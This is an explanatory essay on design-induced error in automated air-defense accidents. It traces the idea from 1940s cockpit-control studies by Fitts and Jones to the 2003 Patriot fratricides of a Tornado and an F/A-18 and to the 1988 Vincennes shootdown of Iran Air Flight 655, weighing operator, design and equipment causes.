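# Design-induced error in weapons automation accidents: the case against blaming either the operator or the machine

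## What is design-induced error?

Design-induced error is a mistake that the design of the equipment, the task or the training made likely for any competent person in the user's place. The idea comes from aviation psychology, and researchers now also apply it to accidents with automated air-defense systems, which combine radar, computers and missile launchers to protect ships, bases or cities from air attack. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces operate such systems.

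A design-induced error is a mistake that a person makes because the design of a system led them to it. Some automated weapons systems have destroyed the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 US Army Patriot missile units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In an accident of this kind, the machine may have done what its makers built it to do, and the crew may have done what their screens and training led them to do. People usually overlook this possibility because they ask only whether the crew blundered or the machine broke. Those who call the accident design-induced error agree that a person made a mistake, but dispute what caused it.

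### Wheels, flaps and 460 pilot errors

The choice between blaming the operator and blaming the machine is older than military computers. In a study that Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) summarized, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones described how the US Army Air Forces of the 1940s divided responsibility for accidents. Engineers answered for accidents caused by broken or badly maintained equipment, and the people who ran selection, training and operations answered for those caused by pilots. No one was clearly responsible for an accident in which a sound aircraft led a good pilot to do the wrong thing.

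Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis encountered a design-induced error in 1943, when he was the only psychologist at Wright Field, the Army's air research base in Ohio. According to Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, crews of P-47 fighters and of B-17 and B-25 bombers kept landing safely and then retracting the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at low speed. Chapanis found that the two controls sat side by side in the cockpit and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the two controls were apart and worked quite differently, and copilots never retracted the wheels after landing. As a wartime fix, technicians put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the landing-gear control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, so that crews could tell them apart by touch. The crews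 of the modified planes stopped making the mistake.

Neither operator error nor machine failure explained the accidents well. Walsh (2022) notes in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* that the pilots were exceptionally well trained and the aircraft were operating as designed. The main evidence that the design caused the error comes from the C-47, which had different levers and whose crews, in the same air force and the same war, did not make the error. This comparison was not a controlled experiment, and Roscoe, who wrote half a century later and largely from memory and correspondence, gives no count of accidents before and after the fix.

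From December 1945, Fitts and Jones's group at Wright Field asked pilots, in interviews and written reports, to describe in detail an error they had made, or had watched someone else make, in operating a cockpit control. The group accepted only factual accounts of real flights and sorted 460 of them into six types.

| Type of error | Reports | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution (using the wrong control) | 229 | 50% | Raising the flaps instead of the wheels |
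| Adjustment (too slow, too fast, wrong position or wrong order) | 83 | 18% | Leaving the fuel selector between two tanks |
| Forgetting | 83 | 18% | Taking off with the flight controls locked |
| Reversal (moving a control the wrong way) | 27 | 6% | Trimming the aircraft in the wrong direction |
| Unintentional activation | 24 | 5% | Knocking a fuel selector without noticing |
| Unable to reach a control | 14 | 3% | Nearly crashing with one's head down in the cockpit |

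Two kinds of confusion accounted for more than a third of the errors the pilots described. Pilots confused the throttle, propeller and fuel-mixture levers in 89 of the reports, and the flap and wheel controls in 72.

In one account, a pilot bringing a C-47 in to land needed more power, reached for the throttle and took hold of the propeller control instead. The engines sounded as if power were coming on, and he was lucky to be far enough out to correct the mistake. He knew the B-25, where the throttles are on the left, but in the C-47 the levers on the left control the propellers. The C-47's design had prevented one confusion among its crews, but it led to another when pilots brought habits from a different cockpit. A designer who studied the C-47 alone would have found nothing wrong with it. Fitts and Jones estimated, conservatively in their view, that more than half of all the errors came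 directly or indirectly from this lack of uniformity between aircraft.

Nearly all pilots reported such errors, whatever their skill. Fitts and Jones suspected that veterans with thousands of hours in one or two older models might be more prone to them when flying a new type.

A report from Burma shows the old bookkeeping at work. A P-47 pilot on his first combat mission saw his fuel pressure fluctuate, tried everything except changing tanks, and changed tanks only when his flight leader told him to. The engine quit anyway. He tried to land on a sand bar, hit the river bank and drowned. When the squadron pulled the plane out, they found the fuel selector halfway between the empty tank and the reserve, where too little fuel could flow. The official finding was "100 percent pilot error". The pilot who told the story thought this unfair, since the dead man was frightened and believed he had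 turned the switch all the way. Fitts and Jones proposed a valve that could not come to rest between two tanks. (They did not pretend that the man had handled the emergency well, and one can hold both views at once.)

Their method has limits that admirers tend to overlook. The pilots volunteered their stories, so the figures measure how often pilots remembered and reported an error, not how often it happened per flight. Some controls may top the table partly because pilots use them constantly. Fitts and Jones also assumed from the start that a great many accidents result from cockpit design, and a collection of errors with no comparison group could illustrate that assumption better than it could test it. The collection does show that competent people kept making the same few mistakes in the same few places.

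Fitts and Jones found the same pattern in their companion study of 270 instrument-reading errors, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). In 36 of the errors, or 13 percent, pilots misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. The errors were not confined to any one class of pilot or level of experience. Fitts and Jones concluded that good design should remove most of them, but only after much more research into how people read dials.

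The idea then entered official language in the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error* (1967). It also spread beyond aircraft. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the old categories to people driving cars and using computers, and found that the classes of control error carried over better than the classes of instrument-reading error.

### Latent conditions, and software that works

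Fitts and Jones studied errors with controls that were within the operator's reach. In a missile unit, the decision that matters may have been made years earlier, in another building. The British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the errors and violations of people at the controls, from latent ones, which result from earlier decisions on design, staffing or training and go unnoticed until they combine with other events. These latent conditions include poor management decisions and flawed technology, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* (2023) explains. In Reason's well-known Swiss cheese model, each slice is a safety barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The person at the controls often provides only the final, local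 trigger.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) points out that an investigator's model of accidents affects what the investigator finds. It contrasts Reason's model with the domino model of the 1930s, in which most of the dominoes concern the person who had the accident. An investigator using the domino model will tend to find a careless worker. Reason's model can also skew an investigation, because every large organization has flaws and anyone looking for latent conditions will find some. A flaw belongs in the explanation only if it made the particular error more likely.

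Software makes such flaws harder to see, because a program malfunctions only when it departs from its specification. Suppose that, under the specification, the computer labels as a missile anything that descends faster than a certain speed and at a certain angle. A friendly jet in an unusual descent may meet both conditions. The computer then labels the jet a missile, and technicians who test the equipment afterwards find nothing to repair, because it applied the rule correctly. Engineers call a system brittle when it fails in unusual or ambiguous situations that its rules were not written to handle.

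According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot's main contractor adapted the logic of the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, a US anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from an engineer at the company. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where speed mattered most and tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Logic that suits the first setting can cause serious errors in the second even if the software has no bugs.

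### How an air-defense engagement runs

An engagement begins when the radar picks up an object. The computer opens a track, its record of that object, with a number, a position, a speed and a label. From then on the operators, who are often many miles from the object, mostly deal with the track, which appears as a symbol on their display.

The system next classifies the object as an airplane, a drone, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile, largely from how it moves. Identification is a separate judgment about whose object it is. One source of evidence is IFF ("identification friend or foe"), equipment that sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply from its transponder. A correct reply is a good reason to think the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply could mean either an enemy or a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong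 code. The crew are supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as reports from other units or the wider tactical situation.

The crew then apply the rules of engagement, the orders that state when they may fire, to decide whether the track is hostile and a valid target. If so, a missile launches and steers toward the target. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, but may have only seconds to do so. Mistakes made early in this sequence carry into later steps. If the computer has classified a jet as a missile, the people deciding whether to fire begin by assuming it is a missile.

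Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person halts it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, on which the two modes are adjacent. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six it gives the operator a limited time to veto.

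If an operator is distracted, puzzled or a few seconds late, the missile stays unfired in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode, one step away on the scale. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch to automatic as trading control to the computer. This leaves the crew in supervisory control, which means that the computer runs the process while people set goals, watch and step in when needed. Hawley adds that Patriot's automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing and gives the crew few points at which to influence the system short of stopping it.

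Patriot was built with an automatic mode because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for a person to work through each step. In its first guidance for Patriot, the Army nevertheless told units not to use this mode, and early researchers had found its logic too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft.

### What the reading claims

Anyone who explains a shootdown as design-induced error takes on three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

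The error was predictable, meaning that a knowledgeable person could have said beforehand that crews with this equipment and training would sooner or later make this kind of mistake, even without saying when. A colleague who got it right on another night does not refute this claim. Most B-17 crews presumably used the right lever after most landings, but the levers were still unsafe. Hawley makes the same claim about Patriot when he calls the 2003 shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". Such a claim is easy to make afterwards, and it is much more convincing when somebody put the warning in writing first.

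The causes were decisions that people other than the crew had already made about displays, software, staffing, training or doctrine. Bode and Watts take this argument furthest. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, a role so small and yet so complex that they are unintentionally "set up to fail". Bode and Watts favor a treaty on autonomous weapons and Hawley spent his career inside the Army, so shared politics does not explain their agreement on this point.

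The third claim is that a different design or different training would have prevented the error. This is the claim with practical consequences, and the hardest to support. Chapanis could fit a rubber wheel to a lever and see whether crews still confused the controls. Shootdowns are rare and nobody can rerun one, so the evidence has to come from simulators, near misses and comparison with other units. The third claim could also be false even if the first two are true, because every available design might have led to some other error just as bad.

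Operators can still be at fault. Fitts and Jones themselves wrote that no design or training would ever stop people from forgetting things. Equipment sometimes breaks, and people are sometimes reckless. The Flight Safety Foundation (2001) advised investigators to look for design deficiencies alongside problems with training, crew communication, physical impairment and supervision. An operator who fires in breach of clear orders, or ignores a warning that nearly any colleague would have heeded, does not have the B-17 pilot's excuse. Hawley defends the Patriot crews of 2003 on the narrower ground that they did what the Army had trained them to do.

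## What did the Army's researchers conclude about the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

The Army Research Laboratory concluded that the soldiers who shot down two friendly jets in the 2003 Iraq war had mostly done what the Army taught them, and that their equipment had known weaknesses that nobody had fixed or explained to them. John Hawley's team traced the errors to choices that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made over some 20 years. The accidents happened ten days apart and in quite different ways, and the team's explanation fits the first better than the second.

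### The Tornado

At 2:48 in the morning on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile struck the aircraft a little below 18,000 feet, killing both airmen instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on a radar's transmissions. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed them to do in self-defense against such a missile.

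The computer had applied its rules correctly. Its criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado coming down to land met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had passed a ground check, and the navigator had set the switches properly, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but a crew unaware of the failure would not have known to use it. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's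 equipment.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had no wide picture of the surrounding air traffic. The board thought that with this picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The board put it at about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The difference matters because the board also judged that the computer would probably have relabeled the Tornado as its path changed, had the crew held their fire. That judgment is a serious criticism of training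 them to fire early if they had a minute, but hardly anyone could have waited if they had only ten seconds.

The system's mode is also unclear. The RAF board wrote that the crew launched the missile, but Bertuccelli's (2004) *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of MIT student slides, notes a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. In that mode, the crew's mistake would have been failing to stop a launch.

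In *Blue On Blue*, a television reporter's account of weeks spent with a Patriot unit, Riggs (2004) recalls that early word blamed the Tornado's crew, who had been killed, and that published reports said they had failed to switch on their IFF. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that they had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The RAF board found that the navigator had not switched off the IFF and that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights.

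US Central Command, which ran the war, also cleared the Patriot crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence and that its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The RAF board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

### The F/A-18

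After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before anything launched. Units left the computer in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. The system could still track a target and select it for engagement, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready. The weakness of this improvised safeguard was that returning a launcher to ready also fired a missile if the system had already selected a target.

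Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which also entered it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, picked up the same object and concluded that it was itself the target. The people at each site grew more confident because the three reports seemed to confirm one another independently, though all three sites had made the same mistake.

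At the command post, the tactical director, who was coordinating the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot, in the rush, what it implied.

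There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, turns on its own seeker as it nears its target's expected position. The seeker found no missile and instead detected the jet of Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, who was killed.

Accounts of the order differ. According to the Washington Post, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's unnamed Army sources agree with Hawley that the order was to bring the launchers up, which they said "cocked the gun". If the director meant to fire, the second accident was a misidentification much like the first, but if the director meant to get ready, the equipment turned a cautious order into a launch. Hawley's version deserves more weight because he had read the inquiry's papers and talked with the officer who led it, but the director's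 intention in those few seconds is hard to establish.

The crew could have pressed a tab on the display to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the missiles had launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the label for White's lead aircraft change on their screen from unknown object to ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time. They waited, examined the flight data and did not fire.

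### How often Patriot fired at the wrong thing

Hawley reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two fratricides, the military's word for attacks on one's own side, were 18 percent of the total. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. The extra incident happened on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, hurting nobody. According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover. Patriot launched nothing that day, so the Army's figure is the better measure of how often it shot at the wrong target.

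Both percentages leave out the friendly aircraft that Patriot watched and did not shoot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio of roughly 4,000 friendly objects to each enemy one. If the computer had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have shown its crews about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew could therefore be badly wrong to fire whenever the computer displayed a missile, even if they were right to think it hardly ever made a mistake.

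Firing quickly also had benefits. The panel judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the Iraqi missiles did no damage and killed no one. The panel called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. If the crews had hesitated more, some of those missiles might have caused damage or deaths.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss, the Texas post that housed the Army's air-defense school. Hawley quotes the question Vane sent the Army Research Laboratory that year: "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Vane described a Patriot operator's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. He complained that operators were not vigilant, did not take in what their screens showed, and trusted the automation absolutely. His complaint gave the Patriot Vigilance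 project its name.

Vane wanted to know how the air-defense branch had reached a point where incidents like these two were almost inevitable. He did not want another dissection of the incidents themselves, which the boards of inquiry had already provided. Over the summer and fall, the researchers read the boards' documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October. They had traced the incidents to a chain of causes that began long before the war.

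The first link is what they called undisciplined automation, in which designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without working out the consequences for human performance. Patriot's operators were to handle whatever the computer could not. Hawley found that designers and testers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether operators could reasonably do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

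One task left to operators was to notice when the computer had mislabeled a track, which operational tests had shown it sometimes did. Developers looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, but never fully solved the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or crew procedures. Ding, citing the defense analyst Paul Scharre, writes that testers had found that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the same error that killed the Tornado's crew. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for such errors, but according to Hawley, nobody ever tested that assumption.

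The users did not press the point because they trusted the system. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had fostered a culture that valued reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry into the shootdowns wrote of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

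Training and staffing made this worse. Units practiced air battles much as they practiced packing up and setting up their equipment, by repeating fixed routines, and the Army then tested them on those routines. Crews who passed thought they were ready for combat. The board criticized these "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions in the battery's control van and at the battalion command post.

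The researchers argued that all this had made automation bias likely by the time the war began. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it, and psychologists had already shown that it leads people to monitor poorly. The researchers accepted Vane's description of the crews but disagreed with him about where the trouble came from. Most of the links in their chain were what James Reason called latent conditions. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that "there really were no surprises" in the assessment.

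The team recommended redesigning the automation so that soldiers make the decision to fire, and developing crews with much more expertise. In Field Artillery's *The Human Dimension Lessons of Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2006), Hawley warned that operators must avoid blind faith in the system without coming to distrust it and becoming "gun-shy".

The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" and that air-defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, not to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

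The panel finished its work in June 2004, months before Hawley's team briefed Vane, so it was not repeating the team's findings. Their agreement is still less convincing than it looks, because the various investigations drew on much the same evidence. The panel heard briefings on the military's own investigations, Hawley's team read the boards' papers, and the RAF board exchanged information with the US Army. The RAF board's description of Patriot training, "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", is nearly identical to Hawley's.

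### Who had warned of it

Hawley says that he warned about the automatic mode 11 years before the war, in a paper that he did not publish. The Army had dropped its early caution about the mode, whose logic came from Safeguard, and used it against Scuds in 1991. Even then, there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992, while working on a project at Fort Bliss, Hawley urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious with the mode, without success.

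Twelve years later Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer from the investigating team, who had a copy on his desk, told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The Army had reduced both the training and the experience of its crews after 1991.

Outsiders can check very little of this story. The version that Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 discusses the 2003 shootdowns and cites research from the late 1990s and later, so it cannot show what the 1992 text contained. A general warning that people supervise automation poorly would be much less impressive than a warning that Patriot would mistake a descending jet for a missile.

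Other sources also describe earlier warnings. Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe. An Army briefing prepared soon after the war acknowledged that too few aircraft were positively identified in past exercises. It also said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

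The battalion that later shot down White had already seen false missiles on its screens in February 2003, when Riggs was with it in Kuwait. He was in its operations center when an incoming missile appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. False missiles kept appearing, an officer reported daily up the chain of command, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles before the invasion, but according to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

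### How far was this machine failure?

Some of the equipment did not work. The Tornado's IFF transponder was broken, and the RAF board concluded that a working one would have prevented the engagement. The cockpit may have given the crew no warning of the fault, which would make design partly responsible. IFF problems also went well beyond this aircraft. The Army's briefing described transponders jammed by too many queries, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that such a familiar problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. Ding argues that, with IFF in this state, even more experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. If so, Hawley's team expected too much from better training.

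The Patriot's software worked as specified when it classified the Tornado as a missile, but the specified criteria were flawed. The first accident required both these criteria and a broken part.

The false track over Karbala is harder to classify, because a radar that reports an object where there is none is malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol proposed that such a track can arise when two Patriot radars in the same operating mode follow one aircraft. A pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later than the first radar's own echo, and the first radar treats it as an echo from something farther away. In Postol's example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond. A radar pulse travels 30 kilometers in that time, which the radar counts as a trip out and back, so the phantom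 appears 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. At certain altitudes and distances between the radars, the phantom's apparent height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a ballistic missile.

Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, had to estimate where the batteries were, and he acknowledges in his title that his explanation is uncertain. Hawley's later remark about interference is at least consistent with that explanation. But Hawley wrote in 2007 that the computer had misclassified the F/A-18, and in 2017 that it had reported a missile where nothing was flying. In the 2017 account, the radar produced a false target, and no amount of training would have kept it off the screen.

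Crews could still prevent a launch against a false track, and some did. The battery to the south held its fire on the lead jet. The next day, by Riggs's account, the battery that had killed White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once, lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot. Its officers did not believe the display and did nothing. These cases are the closest parallel in the Patriot record to Chapanis's comparison of the B-17 with the C-47. Crews with the same equipment, and presumably much the same training, disbelieved the computer when they had more time or when the picture was absurd. But the comparison depends on anonymous sources, and the batteries differed in too many ways to single out one cause.

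Blind trust in automation is the weakest part of the researchers' explanation. The Army had taught the crew that shot down the Tornado to engage early and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms, so blind trust explains that case fairly well, but it explains the F/A-18 shootdown poorly. White died after the battalion had argued for weeks about false missiles, and after commanders had put launchers on standby because they no longer trusted the automatic mode by itself. That night, the soldiers faced a track that, according to Riggs's sources, looked like none of the earlier false ones, and several radars seemed to be detecting it. The director then gave an order whose effect depended on a mode setting. If Hawley is right about what the director intended, the mistake is better described as confusion about the mode, which is still a design-induced error but not the one Vane asked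 about.

Hawley acknowledged a more general limitation of the chain when he called it explanatory in a broad, conceptual way. Its causes applied to American Patriot units in general, including those that hit the nine ballistic missiles. It can explain why an accident of this kind was likely to happen somewhere, but it explains much less about why it happened to these two crews. Vane had also assumed in his question that the accidents were close to inevitable, which was part of what the researchers needed to find out.

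Secrecy makes all this difficult to settle. The Army's board reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified, and several of the harshest phrases about Patriot's culture are public only because Hawley quoted them. Even the people with access lacked evidence. The panel wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, and Riggs reported that none of the electronic recorders in White's case had been working.

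Later testing supports the researchers on one important point, that new software alone did not prevent fratricides. The Army developed new Patriot software to correct many of the faults of 2003, and crews trained through the summer of 2006 to test it, with Hawley's team among the evaluators. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent".

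## Why did the crew of the USS Vincennes think an airliner was diving at them?

Nobody has established for certain why the crew thought the airliner was diving. The best explanation is that someone misread or misheard a number, and that a false identification a few minutes earlier had left the crew with little reason to doubt it. In the 2003 Patriot accidents, soldiers believed a computer that had mislabeled friendly jets. The Vincennes's computer tracked the airliner's altitude correctly throughout the 1988 encounter, but the officers believed each other's reports. The Vincennes is a harder test for the idea of design-induced error because investigators found nothing wrong with the equipment.

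### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was a cruiser built around Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that can follow several hundred ships and aircraft at once. In July 1988 it was in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. The year before, an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the Stark. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that its air force shared with civilian airlines.

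On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers III took the Vincennes toward them at high speed and, with his superiors' permission, opened fire at 10:43. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs what happened next from data tapes and testimony.

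Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:47, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. An operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran. At about 10:50, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. In the same minute, a round stuck in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep its other gun aimed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off desks in the combat information center, the room where the crew worked at their displays.

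At 10:51 the Vincennes told headquarters that it would fire on the F-14 at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. Headquarters agreed but told the crew to warn it first. One officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him with a raised hand. Rogers held his fire when the plane passed the 20-mile mark. Then, at about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who kept the senior officers up to date on the tracks, began reporting that the plane was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:54:05, some 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, while it was still climbing at 13,500 feet, and killed all 290 people aboard.

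| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the Aegis tapes | Altitude that operators remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet (an air tracker) |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet (the combat systems coordinator) |
| 15 | About 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (the tactical information coordinator); 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet (the tactical information coordinator); 7,800 feet (the air tracker) |

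The crew had the plane's correct altitude for most of the flight. In recordings of their radio challenges to the plane, they give its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The air tracker in the table made some of these challenges himself. He later remembered the plane being at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and descending after that, but the challenge on his own channel at about that point gave 9,000 feet.

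The public heard the crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the plane had been outside its air corridor and diving, at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and a speed of more than 500 miles an hour. All of this was wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported when Fogarty's findings came out.

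### How an airliner became an F-14

The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code from takeoff until the missiles hit. The identification supervisor also saw a military code on his IFF equipment, one that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered a plane of this type that could send such a code.

Fogarty concluded that the military code came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his display followed the plane toward the ship, but the area from which his equipment accepted IFF replies stayed over the airfield until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. A military plane parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the ship's query, and the supervisor would have mistaken its reply for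 the airliner's. The main Aegis computer never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

This is the clearest design-induced error in the case. A person who selects a target on a screen naturally assumes the readings beside it belong to that target, much as a B-17 pilot assumed the lever in his hand was the flap lever. Fogarty recommended making the IFF area follow the selected track automatically, but he also recommended a review of operator training, so he did not think the equipment was the whole problem.

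Crowe, who reviewed the findings, denied that the mistake was critical. He thought that even without the code, the plane would have been an unidentified aircraft assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe may have been right about the rules, but the label affected what people believed. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that from then on the coordinator and those around him were convinced they were watching an F-14, although the code never appeared again.

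### Where the descent came from

Fogarty suggested, among other explanations, that someone confused range with altitude. As the plane approached from 11 miles, its range fell through 10 and 9 miles while its altitude rose through 12,000 and 13,000 feet. The coordinator was calling out an update at every mile, so anyone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would have thought the plane was losing 1,000 feet per mile. Crist gives that same rate in his summary of the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered the plane being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. He may have read the wrong line of his display, or given only ranges that others took for altitudes, though he testified that he had reported falling altitude.

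This explanation fits the reports that reached Rogers better than any other. It doesn't explain why some operators remembered seeing the plane descend at 20 miles or more, or why several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of the 7,800-foot memories to the moments after the missiles struck, when the wrecked plane fell through that height. If others also read the figure then and later remembered seeing it before the launch, a single reading could explain why several memories matched. Crowe also thought it was unclear whether the witnesses had reached their conclusions independently.

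The display made a false report harder to catch. Each operator could call up a track's altitude as a number on a small readout, but nothing showed whether the number was rising or falling. Operators had to compare it with an earlier reading from memory or, as Ding describes in *Machine Failing*, calculate the change on a scratch pad or a calculator during a battle. An engineer on the Aegis project had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s, without success. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

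A missing indicator can't explain where the false report came from, though. Every altitude reading on the tapes was higher than the last, so anyone who compared two of them would have seen that the plane was climbing. In those last seconds, the key officers apparently didn't make that comparison.

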